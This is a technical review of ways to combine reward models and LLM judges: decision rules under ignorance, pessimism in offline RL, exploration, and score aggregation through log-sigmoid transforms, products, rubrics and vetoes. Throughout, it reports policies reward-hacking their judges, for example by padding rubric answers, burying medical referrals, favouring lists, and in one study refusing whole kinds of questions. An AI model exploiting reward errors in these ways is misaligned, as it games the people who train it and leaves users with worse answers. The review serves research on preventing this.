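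It is better to measure the correlations directly, using examples with trusted labels. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members, all ranked in the top six, with judges ranked 15th or lower. This raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The strongest judges had been making many of the same mistakes, so a weaker judge with different mistakes added more information.

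However, Li and colleagues construct an example in which a panel becomes more diverse by their measure but its average moves further from human opinion. Developers should therefore also check the accuracy of the combined score.

Correlations measured on ordinary responses may also understate how similar the judges' errors become during optimization. One way to test this is to train a policy against one judge and have another score its responses, as *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) does. Responses that exploited the two stronger judges partly fooled a judge from another family, but those that exploited the weakest judge hardly did. If responses that exploit one judge also fool another, adding the second judge gives little protection, whichever rule combines their scores.

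### Checks from outside the ensemble

Even a small amount of reliable outside information can help. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts again used the model as its own evaluator but showed it the correct answer when it evaluated 10% of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long run. When the evaluator saw answers for 1% of the problems, accuracy declined only slightly. The policy couldn't tell which problems came with an answer, so a solution style that won approval for wrong answers would sometimes receive a very low reward. The problems were mathematical and each had a single correct number, so the result may not carry over to tasks where nobody has a reliable answer.

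For open-ended tasks, the check might be human ratings, running code or looking up sources. Developers should include responses that the ensemble scored highly late in training, since a random sample from the original policy may contain few of the errors that training exploits. They should also check each kind of prompt separately. In Yue and Vance's experiments, overall accuracy and the share of refusals looked the same as in comparison runs with randomly placed rejections, even when the model had stopped answering most questions of one kind. Yue and Vance recommend that, before training, developers test the judge on answers that the model gives consistently, or on a sample known to be correct, and count how many it rejects for each kind of question.

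Outside checks can find shared errors with far less data than it takes to prove that few remain. Afrin and Shihab tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on score inflation from 80 pairs of mathematics answers. The limit was no lower than the largest error the scoring scale allowed. They estimate that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs.

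## When is it right to be cautious, neutral or optimistic?

Caution makes sense when a policy will optimize against fixed reward models, because no new labels will expose the responses they overrate. Optimism makes sense when a developer is choosing which responses to have labelled, because the labels will correct the mistakes. The mean is a good choice when the scores are accurate even for the responses that optimization selects. Both these arguments and the objections to them predate language models.

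### Decision rules under ignorance

In decision theory, a choice under ignorance is one where the chooser knows each option's possible outcomes but not their probabilities. A developer whose reward models disagree is in a similar position, because the scores don't show which model is right. In the earlier example, five models gave response A scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and all five gave response B a score of 1.5.

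The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the maximin rule, which chooses the option with the best worst outcome. This is the minimum rule, and it picks B. The standard objection is that it ignores everything except the worst outcome, however unlikely. If four models gave A a score of 1,000 and the fifth gave it 1.49, maximin would still pick B.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a weighted average of the worst and best outcomes, with a weight of α on the worst. A's value is then 3 − 5α, so the rule picks A if α is below 0.3. One objection is that the problem gives no basis for choosing α. Another is that the rule uses only the two extremes, so a response with scores of 3, −2, −2, −2 and −2 would have the same value as A.

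Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility (1989) uses a set of probability distributions. The chooser finds each option's lowest expected utility across the set and picks the option for which this is highest. The rule is the same as ordinary expected utility if the set contains only one distribution, and the same as Wald's rule if it contains every possible distribution.

If the fifth model is right about A with probability w, A's expected score is 3 − 5w. If the developer allows any single model a probability of up to 1/4, A's lowest expected score is 1.75 and A wins. If the limit is 1/3, A's lowest expected score is 1.33 and B wins. These two values are also the averages of A's lowest four and lowest three scores, so the lower-tail average is a case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. The soft minimum is similar, but it penalizes unequal weights instead of limiting them.

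The usual objection to maxmin expected utility is that its answer depends on the set of distributions, which the theory doesn't specify. The rule can also lead people to abandon their own plans, because new information may make a different distribution the worst one, even if they knew in advance what they might learn.

A neutral developer would treat the five models as equally likely to be right and use the mean. The objection is that having no idea which model is right is different from knowing that they are equally reliable.

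### Learning from fixed data

The strongest argument for caution comes from reinforcement learning with a fixed dataset, where the learner can't try anything new. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) illustrates the problem with a choice among options with noisy rewards. If the noise has a variance of 1, the average of N rewards has a variance of 1/N, so an option with few trials can have a very high average by luck.

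Suppose one option is worth 1 and has 100 trials in the data, while 50 other options are worth 0 and have one trial each. The highest of those 50 results is typically about 2.25, so a learner that picks the highest average will almost always pick a worthless option. If the learner first subtracts 3/√N from each average, where N is the option's number of trials, the good option scores about 0.7, and a worthless option can beat it only with a result above about 3.7. The chance that any of the 50 does so is less than 1%.

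Jin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a single choice, the proof is short. Suppose every estimate is within Γ of the option's true value, where Γ can differ between options, and the learner picks the option with the highest value of

estimate − Γ.

The picked option's true value is at least its penalized estimate, which is at least as high as the best option's penalized estimate. The best option's penalized estimate is at most 2Γ below its true value. The learner therefore loses at most twice the best option's Γ, however uncertain the other options' values are.

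The guarantee therefore requires the data to cover the best option well, but not the others. For tasks with several steps, the data must cover the situations and actions that the best policy would produce. The loss then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded runs, assuming that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. If the data barely cover the best policy, no learning rule can make up for the missing information.

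A neutral learner can also avoid the lucky options if it is given the right variance for the options' true values. If those values are normally distributed around 0 with a variance of 0.25, the best estimate is the observed average multiplied by N/(N + 4). The estimate is then 0.96 for the good option and 0.45 for the luckiest worthless one. But if the variance is wrongly set to 1, the multiplier becomes N/(N + 1), the lucky option's estimate rises to about 1.1, and the learner picks it. Caution is most useful when the developer has no trustworthy assumption about how the true values vary.

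The proof requires the penalty Γ to be at least as large as the actual error. In a reward model ensemble, a penalty based on disagreement among the members can be too small when they share an error.

### Worst-case preference training

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* extends the argument to its ensemble of policies trained on separate parts of the preference data. The guarantee compares the resulting policy with any other policy, and the amount of data needed depends on how well the data cover that other policy. For one prompt, the measure of coverage is

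the sum over responses of (probability under the comparison policy)² / (probability in the data).

If the comparison policy always gives a response that makes up 10% of the data, this value is 10. Guarantees for ordinary DPO depend on the largest value for any policy. If some response makes up only a millionth of the data, that largest value is at least a million, even if no sensible policy would give that response.

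The proof covers only problems with a finite list of prompts and responses, and its bound grows with the square of the number of possible responses. The proof also requires a large ensemble. A 95% guarantee takes 27 members even for one prompt with ten possible responses. The experiments used far fewer members and replaced the exact worst-case rule with a faster token-by-token approximation.

The experimental results were still good. The win rate of ordinary DPO against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply, while the ensemble's rose and levelled off. With each method at its best epoch, the ensemble won 76.1% of comparisons for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while two other cautious versions of DPO won 70.7% and 69.7%. Three ensemble members were enough for this model and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Adding more members made the smaller models worse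 because each member then had less data to learn from.

*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) takes the worst case over every reward function that fits the preference data nearly as well as the best-fitting one. This resembles Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, with reward functions in place of probability distributions. If the data contain little evidence about a response, at least one of these functions will score it low, so the policy tends to avoid it.

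The same idea can fail badly when a model predicts which of two responses people prefer instead of scoring each one separately. Gupta and colleagues give an example with three responses. The data show that the first always beats the second, but contain no comparisons with the third. The policy competes against an opponent that can choose any response, and unknown preferences always count in the opponent's favour. If the policy always gives the first response, the opponent chooses the third and wins. The policy's best defence is to give the third response half the time, although the data don't show whether it is any good. Gupta and colleagues fix this by restricting the opponent to responses that the data cover well.

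Gupta and colleagues' practical method trains the policy against an adversary that keeps adjusting the preference model to make the policy look worse. A penalty keeps the adjusted model close to the original on the data. They tested two versions, P3O with a model that compares pairs and PRPO with a reward model, and used Gemini 1.5 Flash to judge the results. On summarization, P3O beat DPO in 65% of comparisons and REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, in 63%. On helpfulness, it beat DPO in 69% and REINFORCE in 54%, but it won only 33% against Nash-EMA, a method without caution that wrote longer replies with more lists. When Gupta and colleagues asked for concise as well as helpful replies, P3O did much better against Nash-EMA.

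Nearly all of REINFORCE's helpfulness replies were lists, while P3O and PRPO kept the share of lists closer to that in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles did not prevent this kind of drift. A plausible reason is that an ensemble contains only the few functions its training runs happened to produce, while the adversary can use any function that fits the data, including one that gives no credit for lists.

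### The minimum in value learning

Researchers had tested the minimum in another part of reinforcement learning before anyone applied it to language models. An agent that acts in steps, such as a simulated robot, uses a network called a critic to estimate how much future reward each action will lead to. The critic learns from the reward the agent just received plus its own estimate for the next action. Because the agent favours actions with high estimates, it often picks ones whose estimates are too high. Those errors then raise the estimates for earlier steps.

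Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, introduced an algorithm called TD3 that trains two critics and learns from the lower estimate:

target = reward + γ · min(Q₁, Q₂),

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the critics' estimates for the next action and γ is a discount on future reward. On two simulated walking tasks, they compared critics' estimates with the rewards that agents actually went on to earn. The standard algorithm clearly overestimated, and the minimum removed much of the error. TD3 outperformed earlier methods on all seven tasks they tried, although it also included other improvements.

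Fujimoto and colleagues accept that taking the minimum can underestimate. They consider this much less harmful than overestimating because the policy avoids underrated actions, so the errors don't spread to other estimates in the same way. This reasoning applies only partly to reward models. A reward model scores a finished response and doesn't learn from its own estimates, so its errors can't build up from step to step. A policy trained against fixed reward models also lacks the correction that a TD3 agent gets from the true rewards in its environment.

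Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, showed how the number of estimators changes the error. For each action they take the lowest of N estimates, and then they take the highest of these minimums over M actions. If the actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −τ and τ, the average error before discounting is

τ · (1 − 2t), where t = M! / ((1 + 1/N)(2 + 1/N) … (M + 1/N)).

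The next table gives this error as a multiple of τ.

| Estimators | 8 options | 64 options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.78 | +0.97 |
| 2 | +0.40 | +0.78 |
| 3 | +0.13 | +0.56 |
| 5 | −0.19 | +0.20 |
| 8 | −0.44 | −0.12 |

Adding estimators turns overestimation into underestimation, but it takes more of them when there are more options to choose from. Five estimators underestimate with 8 options but still overestimate with 64. By analogy, a best-of-n search over more responses needs more caution to avoid overestimating the winner's score. However, a bias that is the same for every response doesn't affect the choice, so the least biased score isn't necessarily the best one to use.

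Lan and colleagues also built a small task in which underestimation does harm. An agent can stop with a reward of 0, or continue to a state with eight actions whose rewards are noisy but average 0.1. Ordinary Q-learning, which overestimates, was the fastest to learn to continue. Double Q-learning, which underestimates, settled on a worse policy. When the average reward was −0.1, every method learned to stop, and Double Q-learning was the fastest.

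### Why new labels favour optimism

Jin and colleagues subtract a penalty for uncertainty, and exploration algorithms add the same term as a bonus. Which sign is right depends on which errors new data will correct. When a developer collects new labels, raters reject the overrated responses they are shown and the next reward model scores those responses lower, but an underrated response keeps its low score if raters never see it. Underestimates therefore persist even with new labels. With fixed data, the lasting harm comes from overestimates.

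The maximum can be a good rule for exploration, when the developer is choosing which responses to label. It selects a response if at least one member of the ensemble scores it very highly. If that score is accurate, the developer has found a good response that the mean might have missed. If it is wrong, the developer has used one label to find an error that a policy could later have exploited.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested a related method called double Thompson sampling. For each prompt, a small Gemini model wrote 100 responses. The method drew a random member from an ensemble of ten and took the response it scored highest, repeating this until it had two different responses. A simulated rater then chose between them. As with the maximum, one member's high score can be enough to get a response labelled. But the method uses only each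 member's own ranking, so a member with inflated scores has no extra influence.

Double Thompson sampling matched the results of 30,000 comparisons between randomly sampled responses with about a tenth as many. Another method chose the pair for which the ensemble's prediction was least certain. It did very well early on but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept selecting responses already known to be poor.

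Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used this second approach in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, with a larger ensemble and a policy that kept learning. The 9-billion-parameter policy wrote 16 responses per prompt, and 100 small networks predicted which response in each pair a rater would prefer. The rater then compared the pair on which those predictions varied most. In a sentiment task, for example, the rater chose between "positive" and "Neutral" rather than between two wordings of "positive".

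With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained in the usual way on 200,000. Some of this gain came from updating the policy and reward model as labels arrived, rather than from the choice of questions. Asghari and colleagues also extrapolate to a thousandfold gain at a million labels. In both studies, the simulated rater that supplied the labels also scored the final results. Coste and colleagues' experiments have the same weakness.

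Neither study used the maximum or trained a policy to maximize an optimistic reward. Asghari and colleagues used the ensemble to choose questions and a separate single estimate for the policy's reward. A developer can make the same division, using optimistic scores to choose what to label and cautious scores to decide what to reinforce or release.

With fixed reward models, taking the maximum is dangerous because one overrating model is enough to make a bad response win. In the earlier example of a search over 12,500 responses, about 62 were overrated by one of the five models, and one of these would almost certainly win under the maximum. A single model would overrate only about 12, so adding models to the ensemble makes the problem worse.

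### What caution costs

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes caution as a trade in which the learner makes fewer overestimation errors but more underestimation errors. A cautious rule can therefore reject a good response because it is unfamiliar.

Caution is most clearly risky when the penalty measures unfamiliarity directly, because an unusually good answer may be as unfamiliar as a nonsensical one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies such a penalty to best-of-n, using a novelty signal that researchers use to encourage exploration. It proves that the penalty helps in a simplified model, but doesn't present that model as a realistic description of language or reward models. The novelty signal alone can't be used to separate unusually good answers from nonsensical ones.

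A KL penalty has the same weakness because it discourages every move away from the starting policy, good or bad. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that training with a deliberately pessimistic reward model and no KL penalty found a high-quality policy far from the starting point. Similarly, in Gupta and colleagues' summarization results, the cautious policies moved further from the starting policy than REINFORCE did, yet it was REINFORCE that wrote overlong summaries. Caution about particular uncertain rewards can therefore prevent fewer good changes than a penalty on all change.

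How much caution hurts also depends on whether the unfamiliar option is good. In small simulations with three possible responses, Gupta and colleagues varied how often the data included one of them. Their cautious method was a safe default when that response was worse than the others and rare in the data. When that response was better, even a little data could be enough for a method without caution to do well.

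For language models, the most direct measurements come from Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n comparisons. With their largest reward models, the minimum's win rate was 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points below the mean's. These gaps reflect the extra noise in the minimum as well as any good responses it rejected for being unfamiliar, so they don't isolate the effect of avoiding unfamiliar responses.

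In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that caution can increase over-optimization during later training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three penalty strengths, then continued training each version against the mean of three reward models. Their measure of the gap between reward and true accuracy rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as the penalty increased. They suggest that a stronger penalty makes the model's responses less varied, but the entropy they measured after DPO was almost the same in all three versions. The penalty strength in the second stage also varied with the penalty strength in the first, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages.

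## Should a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another?

A high score can reasonably make up for a low one when both measure the same quality, or when users would accept the trade. It shouldn't when the low score marks a serious harm, or a failure that nothing else in the response can repair. A weighted sum always lets a high score offset a low one, so a developer who wants to limit this has to combine the scores differently. Transforming each score before adding, multiplying the scores, and letting some failures cancel the whole reward have each done better than a plain sum in some experiments, although few of those experiments changed only how the scores were combined.

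### What a sum allows

When scores are added, a gain in one quality can make up for a loss in another. Suppose a developer adds a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A response with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety totals 1.1 and beats a response with 0.5 for each, which totals 1.0. Tripling the weight on safety reverses the order, with totals of 1.5 and 2.0, but an extra 0.3 of helpfulness still makes up for a loss of 0.1 in safety.

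The range of the scores limits how much helpfulness can make up for harm. A helpfulness score between 0 and 1 adds at most 1 to the total, so with the tripled weight on safety, helpfulness can offset at most a third of the safety scale. Reward models trained on comparisons produce scores with no upper limit, so a high enough helpfulness score can offset any amount of harm, whatever weights the developer picks. That high score may also be a mistake by the reward model.

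### The log-sigmoid rule

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a different rule by first stating what training should achieve. They want the policy to produce the responses that the starting policy would give if we kept only the good ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response in that set is proportional to

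(its probability under the starting policy) · P(good).

The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/β). With β = 1, the two expressions match if the reward is log P(good). Other values of β raise P(good) to the power 1/β, which strengthens the preference for good responses when β is below 1 and weakens it when β is above 1.

It remains to define "good". Wang and colleagues call a response good if a rater would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score. The reward is therefore

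log σ(r − r_ref).

Subtracting r_ref also removes the arbitrary constant that a reward model can add to all its scores for a prompt.

With several qualities, the goal becomes a response that is good in every respect. If the judgements are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

log σ(r₁ − r₁_ref) + … + log σ(rₖ − rₖ_ref).

The independence assumption is that, for a given prompt and response, whether a rater finds the response helpful gives no information about whether a rater finds it harmless. This can hold even if helpful responses are more harmful on average. The assumption fails when two reward models measure nearly the same thing. If two judgements always agree and each is favourable half the time, both are favourable with probability 0.5, but the formula gives 0.25.

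Wang and colleagues compare two responses that a plain sum can't tell apart:

| Response | Chance of beating the reference on quality 1 | Chance on quality 2 | Sum of raw rewards | Chance of beating both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

The raw rewards are the log-odds of beating the reference. If the starting policy gives the two responses equally often, a policy trained on the sum of the raw rewards still does. A policy trained on the transformed sum with β = 1 gives the balanced response 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8, times as often as the other. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, the ratio is almost 400.

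This is because the transformed reward rises more slowly as r increases. Its rate of increase is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), which is the chance that the response still loses to the reference. For the lopsided response, that rate is 0.55 on the weak quality and 0.01 on the strong one. The transformed reward also can't exceed zero. It is −0.69 when a response matches the reference, so beating the reference on helpfulness can add at most 0.69, enough to offset a halving of the chance of being harmless.

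Far below the reference, however, the credit is close to 1 for both qualities, and the rule behaves like a sum. The transformation therefore does almost nothing if the developer sets the reference too high, while a reference that is too low means the policy stops earning credit when its responses are still mediocre.

### Where the improvement comes from

Wang and colleagues tested the rule with a small PaLM 2 policy and two reward models of 220 million parameters, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They compared it with weighted sums of the raw rewards, with the best-performing weight. A response counted as a win if a larger T5 evaluator scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities.

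The transformed sum won more often than the raw sum, both in best-of-n with up to 191 responses and in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues credit two effects. Best-of-n and lightly trained policies stay close to the starting policy and have little opportunity to exploit errors in the reward models, so the gain there probably comes from requiring both qualities at once. Consistent with this, the transformed sum produced more responses with similar scores on the two qualities, while the raw sum produced more with one high score and one low. Further from the starting policy, the raw sum's win rate fell and the gap became much larger. They attribute this to the transformed sum reducing reward hacking, the exploitation of reward model errors.

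Their experiments with one reward at a time help separate the effects, because there are no other rewards to balance. The transformation still gave higher win rates at every distance from the starting policy. It also reduced two habits that the reward models scored too highly, writing lists and telling users to consult a professional. People would hardly notice the difference between a response that beats the reference 99% of the time and one that beats it 99.9% of the time, and the reward model probably can't measure it. A raw reward still makes the policy favor the second response by a factor of about ten, while the transformed reward makes the policy favor it by only 1%.

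Both parts of the transformation were necessary. Subtracting the reference alone made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt made the results worse.

The definition of a win favours the transformed sum because it counts only responses that do well on both qualities, the kind this rule is designed to produce. A developer who would accept a little more harm for a lot more help might judge the same policies differently. The evaluator was also trained on the same preference data as the reward models.

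### A floor for each score

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) bases its transformation on the Inada conditions from economics, which describe how much satisfaction a person gets from a good such as bread. Each extra loaf helps less than the one before. The first crumbs are worth an enormous amount to someone starving, and another loaf is worth almost nothing to someone with plenty.

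Their version has a floor t, a slope s below the floor and a curvature c above it:

- s · (r − t) if r is at or below t
- ((r − t + 1)^(1 − c) − 1) / (1 − c) if r is above t, which becomes log(r − t + 1) when c = 1.

A search over settings gave t = 0, s = 2 and c = 1. With these settings, raising a score from −3 to −2 adds 2 points, from 0 to 1 adds 0.69, and from 4 to 5 adds 0.18.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the harmlessness reward and added the helpfulness reward unchanged. They trained one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on this total and another on the sum of the two untransformed rewards, then used a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to compare their responses. Excluding ties, the judge rated the first model's responses more harmless 75% of the time and more helpful 52% of the time. Ties made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons, so counting each as half a win lowers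 the 75% to 61%.

The model trained on the plain sum developed some odd habits. When asked about hot dog toppings, it offered good wishes and a smiley face, then a disclaimer that it was not a doctor. The model trained on the transformed reward suggested onions and garlic powder.

The effect of each part of the formula is harder to assess. With the steeper slope removed (s = 1), the model became evasive and won only 7% of the helpfulness comparisons that weren't ties. This is surprising, because with s = 1 the formula never rewards harmlessness more than the plain sum does. Variation between training runs may explain some of it. With the curvature removed instead (c = 0), the model won 65% on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness, so most of the benefit seems not to depend on flattening the high scores. The only baseline was an equally weighted sum, and weighting harmlessness more heavily might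 have achieved part of the same gain.

A high helpfulness score can also still make up for a low harmlessness score. A harmlessness score of −3 lowers the total by 6 points, and an untransformed helpfulness score can raise it by the same amount. The log-sigmoid rule limits this more strictly because it caps how much every quality can contribute.

### Products and geometric means

The sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so the log-sigmoid rule ranks responses by a product of probabilities. OpenAI's safety reward for GPT-5 is also a product, of helpfulness and compliance with policy. The geometric mean, which is the k-th root of the product of k scores, ranks responses in the same order as the product but stays on the original scale.

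These rules fall between the sum and the minimum. One formula covers all three:

( (r₁^p + … + rₖ^p) / k )^(1/p).

At p = 1 it is the mean, as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Three responses with two scores each show the difference:

| Scores | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
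| 0.45 and 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 and 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The mean ranks the third response above the first, but the geometric mean ranks it last. Both rank the second response highest, because an 80% gain in one score outweighs a 10% loss in the other. Under the minimum, that gain doesn't make up for the loss. Multiplying scores works only if they can't be negative, since the product of two negative scores is positive.

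DeepMind used a rule of this kind in Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how Sparrow generated eight candidate replies, four with search results and four without, and showed the user the one with the highest combined score. One reward model predicted which reply people would prefer. Another estimated, for each of n rules, the probability that the reply followed it. The combined score was

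σ(preference score − average preference score) · (product of the n rule probabilities)^(1/n).

The first factor is a centred sigmoid like the one that Wang and colleagues later derived. Because of the n-th root, probably breaking one rule lowers the second factor surprisingly little. With 18 rules, a reply that certainly follows 17 of them and has only a 10% chance of following the last gets a second factor of 0.88. A more likeable reply can make up for that loss by raising the first factor from 0.80 to 0.91. Without the root, the same rule would have cut the score by 90%.

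For reinforcement learning, Sparrow's developers went back to a sum: they standardized the preference score and the average rule score, then added them. Training on preference alone made raters like the replies much more but also increased rule violations. Adding the rule score reduced violations, as did adding conversations in which people or another model tried to provoke violations. Doing both gave the lowest rate. These experiments show that the rule score was useful, but they don't compare the sum with the product.

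### Checklists and vetoes

Many developers now train on rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for answering a particular prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to score a response against a rubric. In explicit aggregation, a language model judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one overall score.

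*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides the clearest test of compensation. It trained Qwen3 models on medical questions and measured their coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the kind of detailed checklist used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the response clearly tells the user to seek emergency care. The first four trained versions below have 4 billion parameters, and the wording of the criteria stayed the same across them.

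| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Under the weighted sum, the policy met more criteria but gave worse advice. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One of them was that the referral should not be buried in text. Two language model judges that were not given a checklist also preferred the untrained model's medical answers.

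The incentive was visible before training. Naming one more relevant item in an answer, without discussing it, raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A policy could therefore raise its score by dropping the recommendation and naming an extra item. When the same criteria were put into groups that counted only if every criterion in the group was met, naming an item no longer raised the score.

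Grouping also changes the credit for each criterion. If the criteria in a group are independent, the credit for meeting one is proportional to the chance that all the others hold. If there are three others and each holds half the time, the credit is one eighth of the group's weight. The policy gains the most by completing a group that it has nearly satisfied, and very little by meeting one more criterion in a group that it will fail anyway.

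ProRubric, the method in the last row, rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. Giving partial credit for each group worked about as well (36.3), as did the judge's overall score, which has no formal "all must hold" condition. The experiment is good evidence against rewarding every criterion separately, but it doesn't show that requiring all the criteria in a group to hold is the best replacement. None of the rewards in the table brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. ProRubric still adds up the group scores, so the policy can still gain by writing more.

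A stricter version put all the criteria into one group. Appropriateness was the same, but coverage fell to 33.5. In about two thirds of the sets of responses drawn for a prompt, every response received the same reward, so GRPO could learn nothing from those sets.

Other developers use a veto, which cancels the reward for the entire response. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary checklist score by a 1 or a 0 for each criterion that describes a known trick, so one violation reduces the reward to zero. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns questions about images, gives partial credit for desirable features but withdraws it if the judge confirms a listed pitfall.

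Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, added their veto after a policy learned to exploit some of the criteria. They examined responses with suspiciously high rewards, wrote a new rubric describing the tricks they found, and applied it in all later training. They report that the sudden jumps in reward stopped and that they could train for longer. They also use saturating scores, which give less and less credit for improving a quality that is already good. Their model scored an average of 5.2 points higher than the model they started from on seven open-ended benchmarks, but those results don't include a comparison with a plain sum.

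*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides criteria into essential and additional ones. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly satisfied. On three sets of training data, models trained with this method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 visual benchmarks than models trained only on whether their answers were correct. The method also changed how the judge checked each criterion, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the zero-reward rule.

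A veto may also cover only part of the reward. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training agents to act safely, gives a whole dimension a penalty score if the agent breaks one of its strict criteria, but then takes a weighted sum over dimensions, so good results on other dimensions can still make up for the violation. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) reduces a criterion's score when its prerequisites fail. For example, a response that gives the right dose of the wrong drug shouldn't get credit for the dose.

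A veto makes the judge's mistakes more damaging. If a response must pass ten strict criteria and the judge wrongly fails each one 3% of the time, independently, then 26% of faultless responses score zero. With an equally weighted sum, the same mistakes would lower the average score by 3%.

Extreme scores can also decide a sum without anyone intending it. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied judges that score each criterion by the log-odds of answering "Yes" rather than "No". For one judge, responses that met a criterion scored 22 points higher on average than responses that didn't, with a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria. Under equal weights, meeting a criterion whose gap is one standard deviation above average (31 points) adds more than twice as much to the sum as meeting one whose gap is one standard deviation below (13 points),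 only because the judge was more decisive about it.

Fan and colleagues tried to equalize the gaps using the true labels. This made the rankings worse, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. On one dataset, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Clipping, which cuts off each score at the typical low and high values for the current group of responses, produced the best rankings of the methods they compared. It still lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, but it prevents a single extreme score from outweighing several ordinary ones.

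### When each score stands for a group of people

Sometimes the reward models represent different people instead of different qualities. Adding their scores then lets a gain for one group make up for a loss to another, even though the group that loses doesn't receive the gain.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train the policy to maximize

(the lowest average reward of any group) − β · (KL divergence from the starting policy).

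At each step, the algorithm finds the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average reward, then updates the policy to raise that group's reward. Developers often don't know which group each rater belongs to, so the method infers it from the comparisons. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats. In the experiments, the method sorted all the simulated raters correctly within four rounds.

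The case for the method starts with the fact that a pooled reward model learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equally large, one pooled model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that corrections after release address only the effects of this disadvantage, because the training objective causes it.

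Policies trained on the pooled model with the 10-to-1 mix beat the starting model 54% to 56% of the time by the majority's standards but only 45% to 46% by the minority's. The max-min policies won 55% to 58% of the time by the majority's standards and 56% to 60% by the minority's. Those policies appear to have learned from an equal mix of raters, so it is fairer to compare them with policies trained on a pooled model with equal groups, which won 54% to 56% and 52% to 54%. The max-min policies were still ahead in every comparison, but the test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be chance.

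The main objection to the max-min rule is that a small group can determine the outcome. Suppose one policy gives 95% of users a reward of 0.90 and the other 5% a reward of 0.50, while a second policy gives everyone 0.51. The max-min rule picks the second, which lowers the reward by 0.39 for 95% of users and raises it by 0.01 for the rest. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), a paper on distributing resources, notes that one person with a welfare of zero makes both the minimum and the product zero, however well off everyone else is. The sum has the opposite fault, because it rates a population in which half have 1 and half have 0 as highly as one in which everyone has 0.5.

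Noise strengthens the objection. A small group usually supplies fewer comparisons, so its reward model is likely to be less accurate, and the minimum may reflect that model's errors. The rule also requires rewards to be comparable between groups. Each reward model can have its own zero and scale, so a group may appear worst-off only because its model produces lower numbers.

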